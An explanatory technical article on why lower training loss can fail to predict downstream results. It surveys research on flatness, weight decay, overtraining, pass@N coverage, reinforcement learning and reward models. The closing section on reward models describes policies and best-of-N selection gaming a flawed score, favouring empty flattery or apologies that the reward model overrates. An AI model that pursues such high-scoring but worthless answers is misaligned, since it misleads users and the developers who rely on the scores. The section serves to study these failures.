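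These correlations are only evidence that flat solutions have useful features, but Liu and colleagues proved it for one artificial language, whose sentences contain equal numbers of left and right brackets. Counting the other brackets is enough to identify a missing one. A one-layer transformer can do this with two neurons, one active when there are too many left brackets and the other when there are too many right ones, or with many random neurons whose outputs add up to the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but the random one has a larger trace because many of its neurons are active at once and partly cancel each other.

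The new task is to count the surplus of one bracket over the other in arbitrary strings. With a new output layer fitted to *n* examples, the flattest solution makes no errors with probability at least 1 − 2^−*n*, which is over 99.9% for ten examples. This is good evidence that flatness can select useful features, but the language was chosen for its simplicity. Even in the larger experiments, the sentences were short and the networks came close to the lowest possible loss. Language models trained on real text may not come that close.

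### Weight decay in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text show a similar effect when developers change the weight decay. Many developers set its strength, λ, to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. They then compared the λ that gave the lowest validation loss with the λ that gave the best average result after fine-tuning. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns new tasks through further training.

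| Model | Training tokens per parameter | λ with the lowest loss | λ with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two values differ for every model except the largest, for which the researchers tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. In the longest runs, a weight decay (λ) of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609 nats, 0.3 gave 2.621 and 1.0 gave 2.706. Before fine-tuning, the λ = 1.0 model averaged 56% on five general benchmarks, compared with 61% for the λ = 0.1 model. But after fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, the λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0 models both did noticeably better than the λ = 0.1 model, which had the lowest loss.

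Only the weight decay differed between these models, so it must have caused the difference in transfer, but how it did so is less certain. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles were generally more accurate at higher weight decay, which suggests that the features were better organised. Higher weight decay also simplified the attention matrices and reduced the gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. They also found that lower loss usually went with better results, and they suggest that for very large models or very long training, a much lower loss may matter more than plasticity.

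### Deep and wide transformers

The shape of a network can also affect the relation between loss and performance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two transformers with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. One had 512 layers with 1,024 features each, and the other had 128 layers with 2,048 features. (They count the two parts of a standard transformer layer separately.) The wider model had a significantly lower training loss, but it averaged 52.2 on 14 benchmarks, while the deeper one averaged 52.3.

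That is a tie, although the models differed on individual benchmarks. The deep model was better at arithmetic word problems (38.1% against 35.3%), while the wide model was better at choosing plausible endings to everyday descriptions (65.9% against 64.9%). A second comparison narrowly reversed the order. Chen and Wei designed a variant called Keel, which changes how each layer combines its input and output. At one learning rate, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the standard design but a better average score, 50.5 against 49.5.

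The researchers obtained these scores by prompting the models directly, so changes made during fine-tuning can't explain the results. A model with many layers may be better suited to multi-step problems, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of depth. The researchers also trained the deep and wide models with different learning rates.

### Brain recordings and molecules

Models can transfer differently because of their weight decay or network shape, but a single model can also transfer worse as its loss falls. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained to predict masked sections of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. One had 46 million parameters and trained on about 50,000 hours of recordings. Between its 29th and 49th passes over the data, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average accuracy after fine-tuning on 23 tasks, such as classifying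 sleep stages or emotions, also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

Some of this decline may be luck, because the researchers chose the earlier checkpoint for its high average on the same 23 tasks. But a different model also lost about two points late in training, with lower accuracy on 16 of the 23 tasks. The late decline was small compared with the value of pretraining as a whole. Even the checkpoint that scored 57.07% beat the strongest competing model, at 55.44%, and the smallest version of the model scored 44.70% without pretraining and between 52.9% and 55.3% with it.

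*LaBraM at Scale* also shows that the ranking of pretrained models can depend on how they are evaluated. Of the 325 pairs among 26 models, 80 reversed order between a linear probe and fine-tuning. An engineer who plans to fine-tune a model should therefore be careful about choosing it with a probe.

Memorisation could explain part of the fall in the EEG losses if they were measured on the training recordings. It can't explain the fall for Sagawa and Kojima's chemical language models, whose loss was measured on held-out molecules. Their model with 4.9 million parameters predicted properties best before the end of its first pass over the data, when it had not yet seen any training molecule twice. Increasing the training set from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually improved property prediction, but increasing it to 5.3 billion brought little benefit or made it worse, even though the pretraining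 loss fell throughout.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Fine-tuning itself can damage a good pretrained model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on an instruction-following dataset, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of that skill and about 2% lower on school science questions, roughly matching a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

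They explain it with two opposing changes. If *L*(*T*) is the loss after pretraining on *T* tokens, and Δ(*T*) is the increase that fine-tuning causes on the original kind of text, the final loss on that text is

$$L_{\text{after}}(T) = L(T) + \Delta(T).$$

More pretraining lowers *L*, but by less and less. If Δ grows with *T*, it eventually grows faster than *L* falls, and further pretraining makes the final model worse.

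Springer and colleagues tested this on small models of 15 to 90 million parameters trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise to the parameters instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and the perplexity after adding noise first fell and then rose with the number of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and with higher learning rates the rise began after fewer pretraining tokens. For small noise with variance γ² in every direction, the expected increase in loss is about ½γ²Tr(*H*), so this sensitivity is closely related to the flatness that Liu and colleagues measured.

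Longer training made networks flatter in one paper and more sensitive in the other, and the learning rate may explain the difference. On a parabola with curvature *h*, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. If *h* is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it allows training to enter them. Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up in the runs that showed flattening, whereas developers of language models usually lower it towards the end.

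Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning rate decay makes pretrained models sharper and easier to damage. Decay probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the small models of Springer and colleagues, sensitivity increased with the number of tokens even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. However, longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, which might have contributed to the increase.

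Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at points where the fine-tuning loss was equal. Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their features had rotated further from the original ones. This seems to be because larger steps change the features roughly in proportion to their size but lower the loss by less than that, so reaching a given loss in large steps changes the features more.

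A smaller learning rate can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Catastrophic overtraining may also require very long pretraining. Springer and colleagues saw it in OLMo-1B beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. We don't yet know whether the larger model would deteriorate with more training.

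### When the pretraining data don't suit the task

Better prediction of the pretraining data may also have little relevance to the new task. Isik and colleagues studied this problem in machine translation in 2024 and, according to Sagawa and Kojima, found that more pretraining data might not improve results predictably when it differed substantially from the downstream task's data. Researchers can't detect this from the pretraining loss, because the held-out text comes from the same source as the training text.

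An engineer can partly distinguish this problem from the others with a linear probe. The probe doesn't change the network, so if its accuracy falls during pretraining, damage from fine-tuning isn't the cause. Probe accuracy fell in the chemical models and in one of the EEG models, where it went from 52.98% to 51.71% as the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949. OLMo-1B, by contrast, improved until the researchers fine-tuned it.

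The engineer can also calculate the pretraining loss on inputs from the new task. If it stays high, the pretraining data probably don't cover those inputs well. In the chemical experiments, this loss fell too, so poor coverage of the molecules was not the problem. Filling in symbols more accurately didn't require features that helped predict the molecules' properties. These causes can occur together, and none of the experiments measured how much each contributed.

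### Flatness and free energy as predictors

Flatness might help in choosing a pretrained model when loss isn't enough. It worked well when Liu and colleagues compared networks with almost equal losses, but badly when Sagawa and Kojima used Tr(*H*) to measure it for checkpoints of a chemical model. The trace fell almost steadily along with the loss, so it was no better a guide, and its correlation with the results after fine-tuning was positive for some tasks and negative for others. A measure of similarity between the gradients of the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks didn't predict the results reliably either.

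The trace has a single value for each checkpoint, but the best checkpoint depends on the task. Flatness may still help in choosing between models with the same loss, but there is little reason to use it to decide when to stop pretraining.

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose free energy instead. It measures how many of the parameter settings near a checkpoint work well:

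$$F = -\ln \int_{\text{near } w^*} e^{-mK(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; mK + \lambda \ln m.$$

*w** is the checkpoint, *m* is the number of fine-tuning examples, *K* is the excess loss on the new task, and φ is a weighting of the parameter settings. λ (unrelated to weight decay) measures complexity. It is smaller when more of the parameter settings near the checkpoint are almost as good as the best one there. In the approximation, *K* is the lowest excess loss near the checkpoint.

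Developers often don't know the new task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei calculate a similar quantity from the pretraining data. Under certain assumptions, they prove that it gives an upper bound on the free energy for the new task. Their criterion can prefer a checkpoint with a higher loss if it is simple enough. This happens when

$$\frac{m}{\ln m} < \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{M \times \text{difference in loss}},$$

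where *M* is the largest ratio between an example's probability in the new task and its probability in the pretraining data. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss 0.01 nats higher than another's and a λ that is lower by 10. If *M* is 2, the criterion prefers the simpler checkpoint for up to about 4,200 fine-tuning examples. With more examples, the lower loss wins. If the pretraining data contain only horses and the new task only cars, *M* is infinite and the bound is useless. Even with a finite *M*, a checkpoint with a lower upper bound doesn't necessarily have a lower free energy.

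Munn and Wei tested the free energy criterion on a small image classifier pretrained on 64 classes and fine-tuned on 20 others. Models trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings often reached almost the same training loss but differed in free energy. The correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 after fine-tuning on the full dataset and −0.89 with five examples per class. For geometric complexity, the best alternative measure, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.44. The comparison didn't include flatness. The training settings that changed free energy could also have affected transfer in other ways, so the correlations don't show that free energy caused the differences in accuracy.

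Estimating free energy requires sampling many parameter settings around each checkpoint, which is difficult for models with tens of billions of parameters. When labelled examples of the new task are available, Sagawa and Kojima recommend the simpler method of adapting several checkpoints to the task and comparing them on a small validation set. A developer who publishes a model for thousands of unknown uses can't do this, and none of the alternatives has been shown to work across such a range of tasks.

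## Long answers and repeated sampling

A language model that solves a mathematics problem makes hundreds or thousands of predictions, one per token, and a single bad one can spoil the answer. The loss is an average over all of them. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution is decisive, such as a minus sign, and the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.001. That token has a loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, which adds only about 0.007 nats to the average. But the model will almost always write the wrong sign, so the solution will fail.

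A model can easily make up 0.007 nats on the other tokens. If its average loss on those 999 tokens is 0.050, its overall average is 0.057. A second model might give the correct sign a probability of 0.9 but have an average loss of 0.060 on the other tokens, for an overall average of 0.060. The first model has the lower loss, but it nearly always gets the sign wrong. Many of the other tokens are only choices of wording, and predicting the wording better doesn't make the solution more correct.

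Small differences in loss also matter more when answers are long. If every token has to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.999, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time. With probability 0.9999, it is correct 90% of the time, although the average loss is less than 0.001 nats lower.

Fang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this averaging makes perplexity a poor guide to performance on long documents, and they proposed a version that uses far fewer tokens.

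### The copying theorem

Veličković and colleagues proved that averaging can hide a failure almost completely. In their task, a network receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must repeat the string exactly. They assume that the network is a decoder-only transformer (one that processes text from left to right) with "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most common position encodings meet. The network always outputs the more probable bit, and its log-probabilities have a floor, so no mistake produces an infinite loss.

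The last assumption is that there is an infinite string of bits, α, such that for every *N* the network copies the first *N* bits correctly and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below 0.5. Then, for every large enough *N*, the network copies some other string of *N* bits wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is at most −ln(1 − γ) plus an arbitrarily small amount. If the network copies α with certainty, γ is zero, so its log-perplexity on these wrongly copied strings tends to zero as they get longer.

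The proof uses a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the transformer's output probabilities for them are almost the same. Flipping one of the first *N* bits of α changes about 1/*N* of the input, so for large *N* the more probable bit stays the same at every step. The network therefore outputs the original bits of α and gets the flipped bit wrong. The floor limits the loss on that bit, which becomes negligible when divided by *N*. On the other bits, the loss is almost the same as for α.

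The mistake would be just as hard to see in the accuracy per bit, since one error in 10,000 bits still gives 99.99%. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is mainly about averaging. An engineer would have to score each copy as entirely right or wrong to notice the failure.

They tested the prediction with a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. They used a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters. As the strings got longer, their log-perplexities grew closer, while the probability of correctly copying the string ending in 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes miscounted and predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

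The theorem proves that a tiny average loss can't guarantee a correct long answer. It doesn't give the length at which a particular network starts to fail, how often users would meet strings that make it fail, or how often long answers are wrong. It also implies nothing about strings too short for continuity to have much effect. Softmax probabilities never quite reach 1, so the limit of a real network's average loss is small but not zero. At 99.9% confidence per bit, it is 0.001 nats. If the network samples its output instead of always choosing the more probable bit, the chance of a random slip is at most *N*γ, which has to be small for the network to copy even α reliably. Gelberg and colleagues studied more ordinary text and found in 2025 that models can keep a low perplexity even when the information they need is out of reach.

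### Best-of-N sampling and coverage

Developers can partly compensate for unreliable answers by sampling many of them. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes *N* answers and a checker, such as a set of software tests, picks the best one. With a perfect checker, the method succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct. Pass@N is the probability that this happens. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

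To succeed at this, a model must give good answers enough probability for one of them to turn up in *N* attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often a model fails to do this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to question *x* in the data, and π̂(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability for it. The formula gives the share of answers drawn from the data whose probability under the model is at most 1/*N* of their probability in the data. Despite the measure's name, lower values are better, because these are the answers the model fails to cover.

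Drawing *N* samples can raise an answer's chance of appearing by at most a factor of *N*. If an answer has a probability of 0.1 in the data and 0.00001 in the model, 100 samples will include it at most 0.1% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well. Best-of-N can do well even if some of the data's answers are wrong. If 10% of them are correct, and Cov at *N*/10 is ε, best-of-N fails at a rate of about 10ε. When only the final answer matters, a weaker condition is enough, because the model may reach that answer by reasoning that is rare in the data.

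### Why cross-entropy is a loose bound

The logarithm of the ratio π/π̂ is the model's extra loss on one whole answer, compared with a perfect model. Its average is the excess loss, summed over tokens. The coverage profile is instead the share of answers whose extra loss is at least ln *N*. If the average is small, only a few answers can have a large extra loss, which gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{excess loss per answer}}{\ln N - 1}.$$

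This bound is often useless for long answers. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then stays above 50% until *N* reaches about 1.3 billion.

Models with the same excess loss can also have very different coverage. Suppose one model gives every good answer 1/22,000 of its probability in the data, which is an extra loss of 10 nats per answer. A second model is almost perfect on 99% of answers but has an extra loss of 1,000 nats on the other 1%, so its average extra loss is also 10 nats. With 1,000 samples, the coverage profile (where lower is better) is 100% for the first model and 1% for the second.

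Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that even in a model with one parameter, the excess loss per answer can grow in proportion to the answer's length. They also trained transformers to find paths of different lengths through graphs. After training, the excess loss grew linearly with length, but the coverage profile didn't depend on path length.

The coverage profile can also approach zero with fewer training examples than cross-entropy needs. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" once in 10,000 cases and "no" otherwise. A training set of 1,000 cases will probably contain no "yes", so the model with the lowest training loss gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.0001 because "yes" is so rare.

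The general proof starts with the training answers that the model fails to cover, meaning those with a ratio of at least *N*. On each one, the model's loss is at least ln *N* nats higher than the true distribution's. A model with many such answers therefore can't have the lowest training loss. The resulting bound doesn't depend explicitly on the answer's length, and part of it shrinks as *N* grows. It applies to the model with the lowest training loss, and only if the family of models includes the true distribution. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can do worse on long answers, although Chen, Huang and colleagues proved for a simple kind of model that limiting the size of each update solves this.

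### When coverage worsens as the loss falls

In another experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on graphs with four valid paths each, only one of which appeared in the training data. For 90% of the graphs, that path went through odd-numbered nodes in odd-numbered layers and even-numbered nodes in even-numbered layers. For the other 10%, the rule was reversed. The graph determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the network to learn during fine-tuning.

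The conflict appears in a simplified version, where a network that can't distinguish the two kinds of graph has to split its probability between two paths.

| Probability on the two paths | Loss | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 94% |

Moving to 90% and 10% lowers the loss and makes single answers more accurate, but it makes five attempts less likely to include the right path. The network is perfectly calibrated after this change, so temperature scaling would not change it.

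In the real experiment, excess loss fell throughout fine-tuning, while the coverage profile improved until partway through and then got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small *N*, but the coverage profile was the better predictor for large *N*. The researchers built the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how common the conflict is in ordinary text.

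Developers can't calculate the coverage profile directly, because they don't know the true probabilities in the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by a tournament. For every pair of checkpoints, π and π′, the developer counts the held-out answers to which π′ gives at least *N* times as much probability as π does. If *K*(π, π′) is this count, the winner is the checkpoint whose largest count against any rival is the smallest:

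$$\text{winner} = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\,K(\pi,\pi').$$

This takes little extra computation, since calculating the validation loss already requires all these probabilities. In the graph experiment, it picked checkpoints with better pass@N than the lowest-loss rule did. The theoretical guarantee is rather coarse. With *N* = 10,000, it can bound the selected checkpoint's coverage profile at a million samples by the sum of the best checkpoint's profile at 100 samples, 0.01, and a term that shrinks with more held-out answers, all up to constant factors.

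### Fine-tuning and overconfidence

Fine-tuning on real mathematics problems can also reduce pass@N. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They used ordinary cross-entropy and trained the model to answer directly, without showing reasoning. These are the results on 500 test problems.

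| Passes over the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single answers became more accurate, but the model solved far fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Chen, Raventós and colleagues explain this with a test of two problems. A model that is certain of both answers but right about only one scores 50% however many times it samples. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 10% has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@16 of 81%. Llama became more confident in its preferred answers during fine-tuning, and many of those answers were wrong, so extra samples mostly repeated the same mistakes. By the end of the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems was already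 lowering pass@256.

In this experiment, the training loss fell. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so the loss on held-out problems may well have risen at the same time. In that case, the decline would have shown up in the held-out loss, though not in pass@1.

Their remedy is to train for pass@N directly. If *p* is the model's probability for the correct answer, all *N* samples miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the new loss is

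$$-\ln\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

For *N* = 1, this loss is cross-entropy. For larger *N*, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as *p* grows. With *N* = 256, the factor is 0.88 at *p* = 0.001, 0.21 at *p* = 0.01 and almost zero at *p* = 0.05. Once the correct answer is likely to turn up in 256 attempts, training hardly increases its probability. Focal loss also reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right, but it doesn't depend on the number of samples.

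Models did best when the *N* in their training loss was close to the number of samples used in testing. Those trained for large *N* did worse at pass@1.

The effect was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. An approximate version of the new loss reached 64.3% after five passes, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy.

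The researchers also trained models to write mathematical proofs for a computer to check, limiting the models' confidence at each step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best single setting raised the success rate on one benchmark from 37.4% to 39.5%. Combining five models trained with different limits gave 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total attempts.

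### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Developers also use repeated sampling to train models. In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the algorithm makes the right ones more probable. If none of the answers is right, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model with a higher pass@N should therefore gain more from RL, although nobody knows the minimal conditions for RL to work. However, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from whether the outcome is right may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the original model.

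Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions in many different ways, then applied RL to each. They compared how well three measures taken before RL predicted the models' ranking by pass@1 after RL.

| Model and what varied in fine-tuning | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, amount of data and number of passes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
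| Mistral-Nemo-12B, amount of data and number of passes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, choice of dataset | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, choice of dataset | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The values are rank correlations. With more passes over the same data, pass@1 before RL often continued to improve while the held-out loss rose, and the result after RL levelled off or got worse. A rising validation loss was mostly harmless in the 4,000-epoch image classifier because it only had to choose a label, whereas these models still had to explore other answers during RL. Pass@64 can rank models fine-tuned on different datasets, but held-out loss can't, because each dataset has its own validation examples. Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations because its results after RL varied little with the fine-tuning.

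Pretraining loss can also predict performance after RL very well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in moves. They then applied RL on puzzles to models of four sizes and fitted a line to each run. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the line's value at a fixed amount of computation was −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with the most, so models with lower loss almost always solved more puzzles on the first attempt. Checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed a similar pattern.

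This is strong evidence that loss is useful when models differ widely in size and training but learn from the same data. It doesn't show that loss can distinguish between models whose losses are close. Loss also predicted first-attempt performance better than it predicted what RL added over many attempts. For the larger chess models, RL barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it further. On hard puzzles, RL made some previously very rare correct moves probable, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

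In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@N before RL generally had a higher pass@N after it. A model four times as large started at a higher accuracy but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain substantially. Pass@32 fell during RL only if they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. When they applied RL directly to a pretrained checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose.

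*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) provides a cleaner test of coverage by comparing checkpoints with similar pass@1. It uses simulated robots that learned from demonstrations. As training went on, the robots became more reliable from easy starting positions but less able to succeed from hard ones, so pass@N for large *N* peaked earlier than pass@1. The researchers collected the same number of attempts from an earlier checkpoint as from the final one, added each checkpoint's successful attempts to the demonstrations, and trained new robots on each combined set. On a threading task, the robot trained with the earlier checkpoint's successes succeeded 37.1% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the one trained with the final checkpoint's. On a task of putting away a mug, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. The earlier checkpoint also did better after RL. But among much earlier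 checkpoints with lower pass@1, the best starting point depended on the task and the length of RL training.

Being able to perform every step of a solution may not be enough for a model to improve with RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints performed every operation reliably but didn't improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a little supervised training on combined operations, RL brought large gains.

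The best predictor of which individual problems RL will help a model solve may be another model that has already been through RL. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studied problems that two small models solved in fewer than about 10% of 256 attempts. Independent RL runs tended to improve performance on the same problems, and existing trained checkpoints predicted the gains better than signals available before training. For one of the models, part of the gain came from learning to finish with a final answer.

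Pass@N can also overstate what a model can do. Many mathematics problems have a small whole number as their answer, so a model may find it by chance in thousands of attempts. This could account for part of the 82.5% that Llama-3-8B reached on MATH without writing any reasoning. Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful solutions to estimate how many used valid reasoning.

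## Reward models and the behaviour trained from them

No existing program can reliably check whether a summary is clear or a letter is tactful. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for better answers. They use the scores to choose the best of several answers (best-of-N sampling) or to train a separate language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

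A reward model is a classifier of pairs. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the reward model has to predict their choice. If the answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer answer 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The loss is again cross-entropy, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

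$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin, so the earlier bounds on the error rate apply. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. It is measured on pairs from the same source as the training pairs, but the policy's answers change during training.

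### Rare answers with high scores

Loss and accuracy are averages over the comparison pairs, so a kind of answer that rarely appears in those pairs has little effect on either. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, which can be one of these rare kinds.

In an invented example, one in 200 of a language model's answers is empty flattery with a true quality of 0, and the quality of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model ranks the ordinary answers perfectly but scores flattery above all of them. A random pair contains exactly one flattering answer about 1% of the time (2 × 0.005 × 0.995), so the reward model is right on 99% of pairs. Best-of-N picks flattery if any of the *N* answers is flattery, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^*N*. Otherwise it picks the best of *N* ordinary answers, whose average quality is *N*/(*N* + 1).

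| *N* | Chance of picking flattery | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.78 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 72.3% | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 99.4% | 0.01 |

True quality peaks at *N* = 14, but the winning answer's average score keeps rising as *N* increases, so a developer who looks only at the scores sees steady improvement.

A less accurate reward model can lead to much better answers. Suppose a second reward model gives flattery a low score but only sorts answers into ten equal bands of quality, and picks at random within a band. About a tenth of pairs fall in the same band, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is about 95%. At *N* = 256, the answers it chooses average 0.95 in quality, compared with 0.28 for the reward model with 99% accuracy.

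Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this with a curve *Q*(*u*), the average true quality of answers whose score is higher than a share *u* of all scores. The expected quality of best-of-N is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight *Nu*^(*N*−1) moves towards *u* = 1 as *N* grows, and at *N* = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. In the flattery example, *Q* climbs from 0 to 1 and then drops to 0 for the top 0.5% of scores. If two *Q* curves differ only in the top fraction δ, their best-of-*N* results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^*N* on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A fault in the top 0.5% can therefore lower the best-of-*N* result by at most 2 points out of 100 at *N* = 4, but by up to 72 at *N* = 256.

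The effect of a larger *N* also depends on the kind of error in the scores. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a larger *N* never lowers the expected quality. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the top scores eventually have little to do with quality as *N* grows, and the expected quality of the chosen answer falls towards that of a random pick. It can fall below that if the errors are largest for bad answers.

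Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of rare answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an answer has an original probability of 1 in 100,000 and scores 10 points above all the others. If λ is 1, its probability rises to about 18%. A set of 100,000 comparisons would contain only about two such answers, so the reward model had almost no data to learn a better score from.

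Real training may never get that far. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simple kind of policy that wrong scores on answers that are improbable enough at the start have almost no effect over a given training time. Errors on rare answers should therefore matter most in long training runs and at large *N*.

Errors on common answers do harm sooner than errors on rare ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty scores in a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the fault was a high score for rare, bad outputs, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, and stronger optimisation then lowered it to 0.40. When the largest error was on an already common output, the true reward fell from the start. Such an error is easier to find in a random sample, though. *Real-Time Aligned Reward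 Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### How far developers can optimise a learned score

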